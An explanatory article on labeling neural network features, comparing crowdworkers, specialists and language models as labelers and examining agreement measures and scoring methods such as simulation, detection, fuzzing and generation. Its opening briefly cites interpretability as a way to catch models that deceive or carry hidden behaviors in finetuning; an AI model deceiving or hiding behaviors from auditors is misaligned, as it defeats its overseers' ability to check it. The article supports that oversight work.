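# Human and automated labelers of neural network features: agreement, biases and blind spots

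## What it means to label a feature

A feature label is a short, plain-language description of what one internal unit of a neural network responds to, such as "the legs of animals" or "words for postponing an event". Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, once wrote these labels by hand. Large networks have millions of units, so language models, and to a lesser extent paid crowdworkers, now write most labels. Each kind of labeler misses different things, and a plausible label can still be wrong.

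Labels matter because a network's output doesn't always show how the network produced it. OpenAI, which used GPT-4 in 2023 to label all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2, noted that a model's answers alone might not reveal whether it relies on biased shortcuts or engages in deception. Labels also let researchers search a network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out neurons partly by their automated descriptions, then used them to detect harmful text, steer a model's behavior and help an auditor find hidden behaviors in finetuned models.

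### Neurons, activations and features

A neuron is a single unit in one of a network's layers. For each input it computes one number, its activation, which is high when the neuron responds strongly. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its neurons has an activation at every token. In many image networks, a neuron has an activation for every region of the picture.

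Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, put this formally. They write *f*ᵢ(*x*) for the activation of neuron *i* on input *x*, and they represent the neuron by the set of inputs that push it past a threshold ηᵢ:

*E*ᵢ = { *x* : *f*ᵢ(*x*) > ηᵢ }

A neuron responds to far too many inputs to show a labeler all of them. Labelers normally see only the top-activating examples, the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly. Hernandez's team used 15 images per neuron.

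Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so no short phrase describes them well. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* recounts the best-known case, a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same one for unrelated concepts.

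Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were developed in response to this problem. An SAE is a second network, trained on the activations of the first. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe an encoder that turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder that rebuilds the original activations from that list. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt activations. Each position in the long list is an SAE feature with its own activation, and researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing. Paulo's team found that labels for SAE features scored well above labels for neurons. They also reported that one public collection of SAEs, covering two mid-sized models, has tens of millions of features.

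Recent work has weakened the case against labeling neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that neurons allow concise descriptions. Within weeks, inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which measured 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share but a larger number of their neurons on each token. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. The dispute is about which units to label. The labeling task is the same for neurons and SAE features, so "feature" can refer to either.

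### One label from start to finish

Take an invented SAE feature in some language model. Nobody yet knows what it responds to.

A researcher runs the model over a large body of text and records the feature's activation at every token. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens. Almost all the values are zero. The researcher then sorts the passages by their highest activation and keeps the top of the list. OpenAI's 2023 method kept the top 20 out of 50,000, according to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024). For the invented feature, the top ten are all about travel. One reads "the 9:40 to Leeds is delayed until noon", and another reads "they pushed our flight back three hours".

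The next step is to mark where the feature is active in each passage, here on "delayed" and on "pushed" and "back". Without these marks, a labeler might think the feature represents Leeds or times of day. Marking requires a threshold for activity, which *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets at 10% of the feature's overall maximum. For images, a mask or highlight marks the active region.

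The labeler then writes a phrase, such as "delays to trains and flights" after looking at ten travel passages. Length limits are common and tight. Hernandez's crowdworkers could write only one sentence, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors* allows 20 words, and one condition of *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) allows as few as ten.

The last step tests the label on passages the labeler has not seen. Suppose there are ten passages and the feature is active in five, which are about a train, a flight, a wedding moved to June, an adjourned court hearing and a software release postponed by a month. A scorer, either a person or a model, reads the label and guesses which passages activate the feature. The scorer picks the passages about the train and the flight, but also a complaint that trains on some line always run late, which does not activate the feature.

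Two of the five activating passages fit the label, so its recall is 40%. Two of the three passages that fit the label activate the feature, so its precision is 67%. The label "words for moving an event to a later time" would have scored higher on both measures, but it would need testing on new passages because it was revised to fit the first set.

EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo's labeling software, says a label can fail in two ways, by being too narrow (high precision, low recall) or too broad (low precision, high recall). Real tests give the scorer different tasks. A detection score measures how well the scorer sorts whole passages, as in the example, while a simulation score measures how well it predicts the strength of the activation.

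### Who writes the labels

Crowdworkers label features quickly and from few examples. Hernandez and colleagues recruited theirs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and required a record of accepted work and a short qualification test. Each worker saw the 15 top images for one neuron, with the active regions highlighted, and wrote a sentence summarizing what the regions showed. Each description took about 30 seconds and paid $0.08. Three people described each of some 20,000 neurons, for a total of roughly $4,800 in pay.

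Crowdworkers also grade labels that someone else wrote, which is simpler than writing them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, paid workers $0.06 per batch of 15 images to tick the ones that contained a given concept. Even for clear concepts such as "lizard", about 13% of the answers were wrong.

"Specialist" can mean two different kinds of people. One is a specialist in interpretability, who knows how features behave and may look well beyond the top examples, for instance at weak activations or at the tokens that the feature makes the model more likely to produce. On Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAEs for many open models, a researcher can check various statistics on a feature before choosing a label. This work takes time, which limits sample sizes. In EleutherAI's comparison, one researcher labeled 35 features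 while the language models labeled 350.

Other experts know the subject matter of the inputs, and a labeler can have either kind of expertise without the other. A radiologist may not know what an SAE is and still see at once what twelve highlighted scans have in common. *Beyond Label Attention* (2024) is about a model that assigns medical codes to clinical text, and its human evaluation included a survey form for identifying features. In such work, a labeler who cannot tell two diagnoses apart will give both the same vague label. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that their crowdworkers might favor simple descriptions over ones that require domain knowledge, and that a specialized field may need expert raters.

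Language models usually get the same material as crowdworkers, in text form. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the explainer model (the model that writes the label) receives the ten passages that activate the feature most strongly, with the active tokens highlighted. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors* uses passages from several activation levels, including some where the feature is inactive. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes how explainer models that accept images can do the image version of the task too, with or without the active regions highlighted. Paulo and colleagues showed only 32 tokens per passage, and they acknowledge that such short excerpts make it harder to label features with complex patterns.

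Automated labeling is attractive because it is fast and cheap, even though GPT-4's labels in OpenAI's 2023 work were worse than human ones. EleutherAI measured about three seconds per label on a single graphics card. At July 2024 prices, it estimated that a million labels would cost $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so even the more expensive model cost about a third of a cent per label. Labeling costs more when the model does more than read examples. MAIA, an agent built on a language model, generates and edits images, checks how the neuron responds and plans further tests. Oikarinen's team paid about $65 to label 100 neurons of one image network with MAIA and $116 for 100 of another, reruns included, which is several times what three crowdworkers cost per neuron.

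### Agreement between labelers

Labeling a feature raises three separate questions: whether labelers agree with each other, whether the label predicts the feature's activity, and what the feature does inside the model. Researchers and readers often treat an answer to one as an answer to the next.

Two labelers who both see the ten travel passages will probably both write "delays to trains and flights". Their labels agree, but neither label covers the wedding. Agreement shows that different people draw the same conclusion from the same evidence, but that evidence may be unrepresentative.

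Agreement between labelers is hard to measure. Two of Hernandez's crowdworkers described the same neuron as "whiskers of animals and flowers" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus", and it is unclear whether these descriptions agree. Researchers often avoid this problem by giving raters a fixed choice, such as whether a passage activates the feature or whether a label is acceptable, and counting the matches.

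Raw counts flatter the raters when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each judge 100 passages, and each calls 90 of them inactive:

| | Rater B: active | Rater B: inactive |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: active** | 5 | 5 |
| **Rater A: inactive** | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 passages, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Two people who answered at random, each saying "inactive" 90% of the time, would both say "inactive" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of passages and both say "active" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%.

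Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The 0.44 is a fairer measure of agreement between these two raters, because each found ten active passages but they had only five in common.

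Agreement can also remain high after the correction for chance. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators judged whether the labels for 40 features were plausible enough to pass. They agreed on 92.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.826. Raw agreement was barely higher than in the invented case, but kappa was almost twice as high because chance alone would have produced only about 57% agreement. On a separate question about how the parts of a label relate to each other, the annotators agreed on only 70.0%, but kappa was still 0.576.

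Percent agreement alone can be misleading. In *C²R* (2026), three people and the model GPT-5-mini each used labels to predict in which passages 30 features would be active. The people's predictions matched the model's 97.3% of the time, but the label scores calculated from the two sets of predictions had a correlation of only 0.74. *C²R* treats both figures as support for using the model in place of people. The 97.3% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the passages had active features.

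### Prediction and function

The test on new passages addresses the second question, whether the label predicts activity. A label can pass this test without singling out one feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalyzes 722 of the hand-written labels that Marks and colleagues published for features of two language models. The 722 features share only 235 distinct labels, and 101 of them are labeled "plural nouns". That label may be accurate for all 101, but a researcher can't use it to tell which one is active. Identifying one feature among 722 takes about 9.5 bits of information. The labels supply about 6.65 bits, and the missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among roughly seven features.

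A label can predict when a feature activates without identifying its causal role in the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might lead later layers to capitalize the next word, or it might help keep count of sentences. The label "full stops" predicts the neuron's activity perfectly in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Huang, Geiger and colleagues propose two tests in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. An observational test checks whether the neuron is active on all and only the inputs that fit the label. An intervention test checks whether the neuron causally carries the concept in the label, which requires changing the neuron's activation and observing the effect.

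A description of the inputs that activate a feature can differ completely from a description of its effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation when active, but has no simple description in terms of inputs. They call this an output feature. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the word "John" in response to two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron looks polysemantic, but it contributes the same thing to the output both times. The automated description of when it activates does not mention John.

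## Scoring labels by simulating the feature

The usual way to test whether a label predicts a feature's activity is simulation, in which the scorer uses the label to predict the feature's activation at every token. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) introduced the method as part of OpenAI's GPT-2 project. Simulation takes a lot of compute and penalizes overly broad labels too little, and most later scoring methods are attempts to fix one or both problems.

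### Explain, simulate, score

The subject model, which contains the neuron, was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 read passages along with the neuron's activation at each token and wrote a short label. GPT-4 then served as the simulator, using the label to predict an activation for every token in text given without activations.

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of activations. Write *a*ᵢ for the real activation at token *i* and *s*ᵢ for the predicted one. Over *N* tokens,

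ρ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − μₐ)(*s*ᵢ − μₛ) / (σₐ σₛ)

where μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and about 0 if the label is no help. The scale of the predictions doesn't matter, only their pattern.

Random text makes a poor test set, because a neuron that is rarely active may not activate on it at all. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which use a test set that mixes top-activating passages with random ones. Huang and colleagues say this test set held ten passages, five of each kind. Another reason for the mixture, according to Atkinson and Feucht, is that a polysemantic neuron's top passages at least show whether the method would work on a neuron with one clear meaning.

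Most neurons still scored poorly. In layer 10, the average top-and-random score was 0.147. Over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons reached 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behavior. The team also searched for directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that would be easier to label, alternating between writing a label for a direction and adjusting the direction to raise the label's score. The resulting directions averaged 0.718 in the same layer, which is a large improvement, but the search was optimizing the same score used to evaluate it.

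Correlation was a substitute for a more demanding test, the ablation score. In that test the researchers run the subject model with the neuron's real activations replaced by the simulated ones, and measure how much the model's output changes. Let *m*(*x*) be the model's normal next-token probabilities on text *x*, *s*(*x*) the simulated activations and μ the neuron's mean activation. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged here over token positions. Then

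ablation score = 1 − E[JSD(*m*(*x*, *n* = *s*(*x*)) ‖ *m*(*x*))] / E[JSD(*m*(*x*, *n* = μ) ‖ *m*(*x*))]

The score is 1 if replacing the neuron's real activations with simulated ones leaves the output unchanged, and 0 if the simulated activations do no better than holding the neuron at its mean. Computing this score takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

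They also checked the score against people's judgments. GPT-4 both wrote and read the labels, so a label might have been useful to GPT-4 but meaningless to anyone else. Atkinson and Feucht report that people preferred the labels with higher scores, which makes this unlikely. That preference is weaker evidence that the labels are accurate, because a reader who sees only activating passages can't tell that a label is too broad.

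The other check compared GPT-4 with human simulators. Larger models simulated better, but none did as well as people. A low score can therefore mean a bad label or a bad simulator. Paulo and colleagues later found the same ambiguity with newer models, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores on average than Llama 3.1 70B.

### How the choice of negatives changes the score

Leo Gao, a researcher on the OpenAI project, discovered a "don't stop" neuron and was the first to notice that the labels were too broad. EleutherAI uses a similar example, a feature that activates on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow.

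Suppose a test set has 100 tokens and the feature is active, always at strength 1, on ten of them. Five follow "don't" and five follow "won't". A simulator with the label "the word stop" predicts 1 on every "stop" and 0 elsewhere. If *q* is the share of tokens it marks, the covariance between real and predicted activations is 0.1(1 − *q*), and the standard deviations are 0.3 and √(*q*(1 − *q*)). The correlation simplifies to

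ρ = ⅓ √((1 − *q*) / *q*)

The result depends on how many ordinary uses of "stop", as in "the next stop is Leeds", happen to be in the test set:

| Ordinary uses of "stop" | Recall of "the word stop" | Precision of "the word stop" | Correlation for "the word stop" | Correlation for "'stop' after 'don't'" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 40 | 100% | 20% | 0.33 | 0.69 |

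The feature and the labels are the same in every row. With no ordinary uses of "stop", the broad label looks perfect. With 10, it scores just below the narrow label, and with 40, it scores much lower. The negatives, which are the inputs on which the feature is inactive, limit how informative the score can be.

Top-and-random test sets rarely contain the negatives that would expose an overly broad label. Huang and colleagues worked out the odds for a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". If a fraction *p* of passages in the corpus contain "2001", the chance that at least one of five random passages does is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, or roughly 5*p* for small *p*. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the test will miss the error about 99.5% of the time and give a perfect score to a label with 50% precision.

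A label that is too narrow lacks this protection, because half of the test passages activate the feature and the label will fail on some of them. This asymmetry biases the score toward recall. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the OpenAI score depends disproportionately on recall, and that precision is extremely expensive to evaluate when GPT-4 does the simulating. The paper instead used Neuron to Graph, whose labels are short word patterns with wildcards. A program can match these patterns against text without a language model, so measuring precision takes little compute, but the patterns can express far less than a sentence can.

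### An audit of high-scoring labels

Huang and colleagues tested how reliable high-scoring labels were. They randomly selected 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8.

For each label, they built two sets of sentences. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron activated. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found that over 95% were valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

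Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, averaged 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons got an F1 of zero, so the real labels carried information. But a neuron labeled as responding to four-digit years activated on "1959" and not on "2003", and one labeled "days of the week" did not activate on "Thursday".

The correlation between F1 and the original GPT-4 score was −0.1, but every label in the sample had already scored between 0.8 and 1. A correlation over such a narrow range would be weak even if the score worked well across all neurons, so the absolute error rates are stronger evidence.

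The low recall is surprising for a score with a recall bias. Part of the explanation is probably that the OpenAI score used each neuron's strongest passages, while Huang's team counted any activation above zero. A label can cover nearly all the strong activations and still miss many of the weak ones. OpenAI had claimed only that these labels covered top-activating behavior. The audit doesn't contradict that claim, but it does show that "top-activating" is a serious restriction.

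Some errors come from the wording of the labels. More than 30% of the OpenAI labels contain the phrase "related to". Another common form names a general category and then narrows it, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". Huang and colleagues point out that this label leaves unclear whether the neuron should activate on a question mark. A scorer has to choose a reading, and that choice affects the score.

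The intervention test produced worse results. The team chose tasks that depend on a concept, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They ran the model on that prompt but replaced the chosen neurons' activations with those from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons represent the year, the model should answer 2001. The tasks covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together account for about 80,000 of the labels.

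For each concept, Huang and colleagues ranked neurons by the score of the relevant label and intervened on a growing share of them, starting from the top. On most tasks this worked about as well as picking neurons at random, though labels about numbers did better than chance. Neurons chosen by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words had far larger effects. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the total effect. So some neurons did matter for these tasks, but the labels failed to identify them. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing one neuron was enough, and they suggest that single neurons may be the wrong unit for causal claims. These results all come from one old model, GPT-2 XL.

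Paulo and colleagues score labels that describe a feature's effects instead of its inputs. They strengthen the feature while the model writes, then measure how much more likely a scorer finds the label after reading the altered text than after reading normal text. The interventions being compared must be equally strong, because a strong enough intervention makes any model repeat itself in a way that is easy to describe. In one late layer of Gemma 2 9B, these scores had a slight negative correlation with scores based on inputs. Some features that seem to have no good label are therefore easier to describe by their effect on the output.

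### Sanity checks on the metrics

The audit covered one metric and one set of labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 metrics from across the field. It treats every evaluation as a comparison between two lists of numbers, one for the neuron's activation on each input and the other for whether the input fits the label. The metrics differ in how they turn the two lists into a score.

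In a common test, people see the top-activating inputs and judge whether the label fits them. In Oikarinen's terms, this measures only recall, so it doesn't penalize labels that are too broad. If a neuron responds to dogs and cats, "pet" and "animal" both get full marks. Measuring only precision doesn't penalize labels that are too narrow, so "dog", "cat" and "pet" all score perfectly.

Their two sanity checks damage a correct label, which should lower its score on a sensible metric. The Missing Labels Test removes a random half of the inputs that fit the label, to imitate a label that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds random inputs until the label covers twice as many, to imitate one that is too broad. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. The team ran the tests on image and language models and on idealized neurons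 that match a concept exactly.

The table gives the share of real neurons for which the score fell:

| Metric | Missing Labels Test | Extra Labels Test | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | no |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | no |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | no |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | no |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% | no |
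| Correlation, uniform sample | 99% | 100% | yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | yes |

Cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve and intersection over union also passed. Intersection over union is the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

Most of the failures occur because features are rare. Plain accuracy counts every input equally, and nearly all inputs neither fit the label nor activate the neuron, so a label can double in breadth and still be right about more than 99% of inputs. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on activating and inactive inputs, but the second rate barely changes when the label is wrong about a few more of the many inactive inputs. When a concept was present in over 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passed the Extra Labels Test, but SAE features are usually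 far rarer.

Correlation, the metric used in simulation scoring, passes when the inputs are a uniform sample and fails when they are a mix of top-activating and random inputs. Oversampling strong activations makes correlation behave more like recall, and Oikarinen and colleagues use this to explain why Huang's team found low F1 scores for labels that OpenAI had scored highly. They also measured how reliably each metric ranks a correct label above wrong ones, using neurons whose function they knew. Correlation on a uniform sample scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 on the top-and-random sample.

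The tests damage labels at random, which is not how real labels go wrong. But Oikarinen's team got nearly identical results when it repeated the Extra Labels Test with real broader categories in place of random additions. A more serious limitation is that the tests are easy to pass. A drop of 0.001 counts, so a metric could pass while hardly separating good labels from mediocre ones. The team presents the tests as a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity, for example, passed both but is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

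*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) followed the recommendation and used correlation to evaluate labels with crowdworkers. This costs more because people must also judge inputs on which the neuron is inactive. Uniform sampling is also hard for sparse features. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a typical SAE feature activates on under 0.01% of passages, so a uniform sample of 1,000 passages would probably contain none that activate it.

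### Detection, fuzzing and generation

Simulation is slow because it requires a prediction at every token. EleutherAI developed methods that require only a yes-or-no answer.

In detection, the scorer sorts whole passages. For each feature, EleutherAI used 50 activating passages, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random passages on which the feature was inactive. Weak activations therefore counted as much as strong ones, unlike in the top-and-random method.

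Fuzzing tests whether the label identifies the right tokens. Every passage contains the feature, with some tokens marked as active. In 50 of the 70 passages the marks are correct, and in the other 20 they fall on random inactive tokens. The scorer decides which passages have correct marks. EleutherAI graded both tasks by balanced accuracy.

A label can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that is mostly active on "is". Its label describes verbs that connect a subject with further details, often in formal writing. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognized the right kind of word once it was marked. It scored 0.43 on detection, because almost any passage contains such a verb. A high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that the label describes the right word but is wrong about the context.

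In EleutherAI's first comparison, the average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score. The later study by Paulo and colleagues measured the two separately on 800 labels and found correlations with simulation of 0.74 for fuzzing and 0.46 for detection. The gap makes sense because simulation and fuzzing both reward finding the right token. Still, one feature active on parts of web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator had to work out which parts would be active.

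Paulo's team also had people rate how well labels described passages, on a scale from 1 to 4, for 81 features. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing and detection therefore match human judgment about as well as simulation does, and they take less compute. But the raters judged one passage at a time, so "the word stop" would seem to describe any passage well if the feature is active on "stop" there.

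Cost is the clearest advantage. Paulo and colleagues estimated the price of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each:

| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The faster form of simulation needs the model's probabilities for the prompt tokens, which the companies behind the leading closed models did not provide. Anyone using those models had to simulate token by token, which cost roughly 30 or more times as much as detection. Paulo's team also tried comparing labels and passages with a small text-embedding model. This cost about $50 per 100,000 features, but the scores had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the human ratings.

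Neither detection nor fuzzing removes the recall bias. In a detection test for the "stop" feature, the label "the word stop" correctly classifies all 50 activating passages. If one of the 20 random passages contains an ordinary "stop", the label correctly classifies the other 19, and its balanced accuracy is 97.5%. The narrow label "'stop' after 'don't'" misses half of the activating passages and scores 75%. The broad label would do just as well in fuzzing, because a randomly placed mark almost never lands on an ordinary "stop".

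In EleutherAI's early tests of fuzzing, the scorer, Llama 3 70B, also did very badly at rejecting wrongly marked passages. The wrong marks were on random tokens, which should have made them easy to spot.

In generation scoring, a language model reads the label and writes new passages that should activate the feature. The score is the share that do, which measures the label's precision directly. EleutherAI had a model write ten passages for each of 300 labels and found that many labels led to passages that did not activate their feature. A passage might fail because the label lacks necessary context or because the model wrote a poor example.

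Its weakness is recall. A model given the label "the word stop" may write ten sentences with "don't stop" and none with "won't stop", and a label that covers only "don't" would score perfectly. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that this problem is inherent to the method, because generated examples never include everything that fits a label. Some generation methods compare the average activation on generated examples with the average on unrelated ones. The original evaluation of MAIA, the agent that runs experiments to label neurons in image networks, used such a method. The comparison is a version of the mean activation difference, which fails the Missing Labels Test because removing half of the matching inputs at random does not change the average of the rest.

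Generation could make up for detection's weakness because it catches labels that are too broad, while detection catches those that are too narrow. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score where possible, but they propose pairing fuzzing with detection, and both miss broad labels for the same reason.

### Negatives that resemble the feature

A more direct remedy is to test labels on near misses. Most of the features Paulo's team studied are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so random negatives cover all sorts of topics. They can show that a feature doesn't respond to football or tax law, but not whether it responds to a word in any context or only in one, because the word seldom appears in them.

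EleutherAI looked for near misses among similar features. Each SAE feature has a decoder direction, the pattern it adds when the SAE rebuilds the model's activations. Features with similar directions often respond to related things, partly because large SAEs tend to split one broad feature into several narrow ones. Passages that activate a neighboring feature can therefore serve as negatives. For the "stop" feature, a neighbor might respond to bus stops or to orders to halt, and the label "the word stop" would not rule out either. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier findings that a significant fraction of labels don't distinguish between similar features, so many existing scores would probably be lower on such a test.

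Neighboring features are often active in the same passage, so a passage chosen as a negative because it activates a neighbor may also activate the original feature. EleutherAI did not fully account for this and left the results in an appendix. The later study by Paulo and colleagues describes choosing negatives this way as a potential approach, and lists the selection of non-activating examples among the parts of scoring that still need work.

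## Studies of crowdworkers

Researchers have asked crowdworkers to write labels, rate how understandable features are, guess which images activate a neuron, and check labels that automated methods produced. Writing labels is closest to the real labeling task, but free-text answers are the hardest to compare. Agreement is much easier to count when people only pick images or tick boxes.

### Three labels for every neuron

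*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* introduced MILANNOTATIONS, a dataset of crowdworkers' labels for neurons in seven vision models, with three labels per neuron. To qualify, workers had to pick the best description for two neurons from a model outside the dataset. The instructions warned that the highlighted regions might show several different things, so workers could list unrelated objects.

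For some neurons the three workers' labels are nearly the same, such as "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs". For another neuron the workers wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three may have seen the same shapes, but a scorer will accept a picture of a chain under either of the first two labels and reject it under "brown snakes".

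The team measured agreement with BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning as well as spelling. A language model turns each word into a vector that depends on the words around it. The method then pairs each word in one label with the most similar word in the other. With word vectors *x*ᵢ and *y*ⱼ scaled to length 1, and |*x*| and |*y*| the numbers of words,

R = (1/|*x*|) Σᵢ maxⱼ *x*ᵢ·*y*ⱼ

P = (1/|*y*|) Σⱼ maxᵢ *x*ᵢ·*y*ⱼ

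BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R)

Identical labels score 1. Unrelated English sentences usually score well above 0, so researchers often rescale the scores to bring such pairs close to 0. The low values here suggest that these scores were rescaled.

The table compares the workers' agreement with each other to their agreement with MILAN, a captioning model that the team trained on the workers' labels. For these scores, MILAN labeled networks that were not in its training data:

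| Network | Training images | Workers with each other | MILAN with workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet | Places365 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| ResNet152 | ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| ResNet152 | Places365 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| BigGAN | ImageNet | 0.26 | 0.34 (both BigGANs) |
| BigGAN | Places365 | 0.24 | 0.34 (both BigGANs) |
| DINO | ImageNet | 0.23 | 0.34 |

MILAN's labels match the workers' labels more closely than the workers' labels match one another. This doesn't make MILAN a better labeler, because a label in typical wording will be fairly close to everyone's, just as the average of several guesses is closer to most of them than they are to one another. MILAN's wording is more uniform. Its labels average 2.7 words from a vocabulary of about 1,000, while the workers' average 4.5 words from a vocabulary of about 4,600.

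BERTScore can also obscure how labels disagree. "The left edge of round objects" and "the right edge of round objects" share almost every word but describe different parts of an image. "Brown snakes" and "long, thin objects" share no words, yet everything that fits the first label also fits the second. Unlike Cohen's kappa, the score doesn't correct for stock phrases. Words such as "objects" and "animals" appear in labels for many neurons, so two workers could get some credit for labels that say little about the neuron they were shown. Comparing labels from different neurons would show how much of the 0.17 to 0.27 comes from such common words.

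### Agreement without shared wording

People can see the same pattern and still describe it differently. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, using five annotators and a network that classifies birds. They trained a small extra network to condense the classifier's 4,096 features into five per species, with almost no loss of accuracy. They then produced about 1,500 maps for 691 images of 12 species, each showing which part of an image activated a feature that mattered to the classification.

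The annotators saw all the maps for a species together, sorted them into groups and named the groups. They could merge groups, move maps between them and leave out any map that made no sense. They recognized a concept in a large fraction of the maps, and their groups overlapped substantially, but their wording was inconsistent. One person might write "throat" and another "neck" for the same maps. BERTScore would count part of that difference as disagreement, so the low MILANNOTATIONS scores may understate how often workers noticed the same thing.

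Five annotators and 12 species are a small sample. The task was also probably easier than writing MILANNOTATIONS labels, because photographs of one bird species have a limited number of parts to tell apart, while a MILANNOTATIONS worker had to find what 15 images of possibly unrelated scenes had in common.

*Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured how interpretable units are without using verbal labels. Participants saw example images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine models. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

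Because each choice has a correct answer, this design tests prediction as well as agreement, but it can't show whether people could have written a useful label. A participant may match two images by texture without being able to describe the texture, or may choose correctly using a rule that is far too broad. The rule "animals" is enough to choose a dog over a building, even if the unit responds only to dogs.

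Ratings of interpretability give even less information about labels. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), crowdworkers rated the interpretability of SAE features and neurons from a small language model, Pythia-70M, on a scale from 0 to 100. These ratings are separate from the labels the team wrote by hand. The crowdworkers rated SAE features as significantly more interpretable than neurons, and features from the team's circuits (groups of features that together drive a particular behavior) as more interpretable than randomly chosen features.

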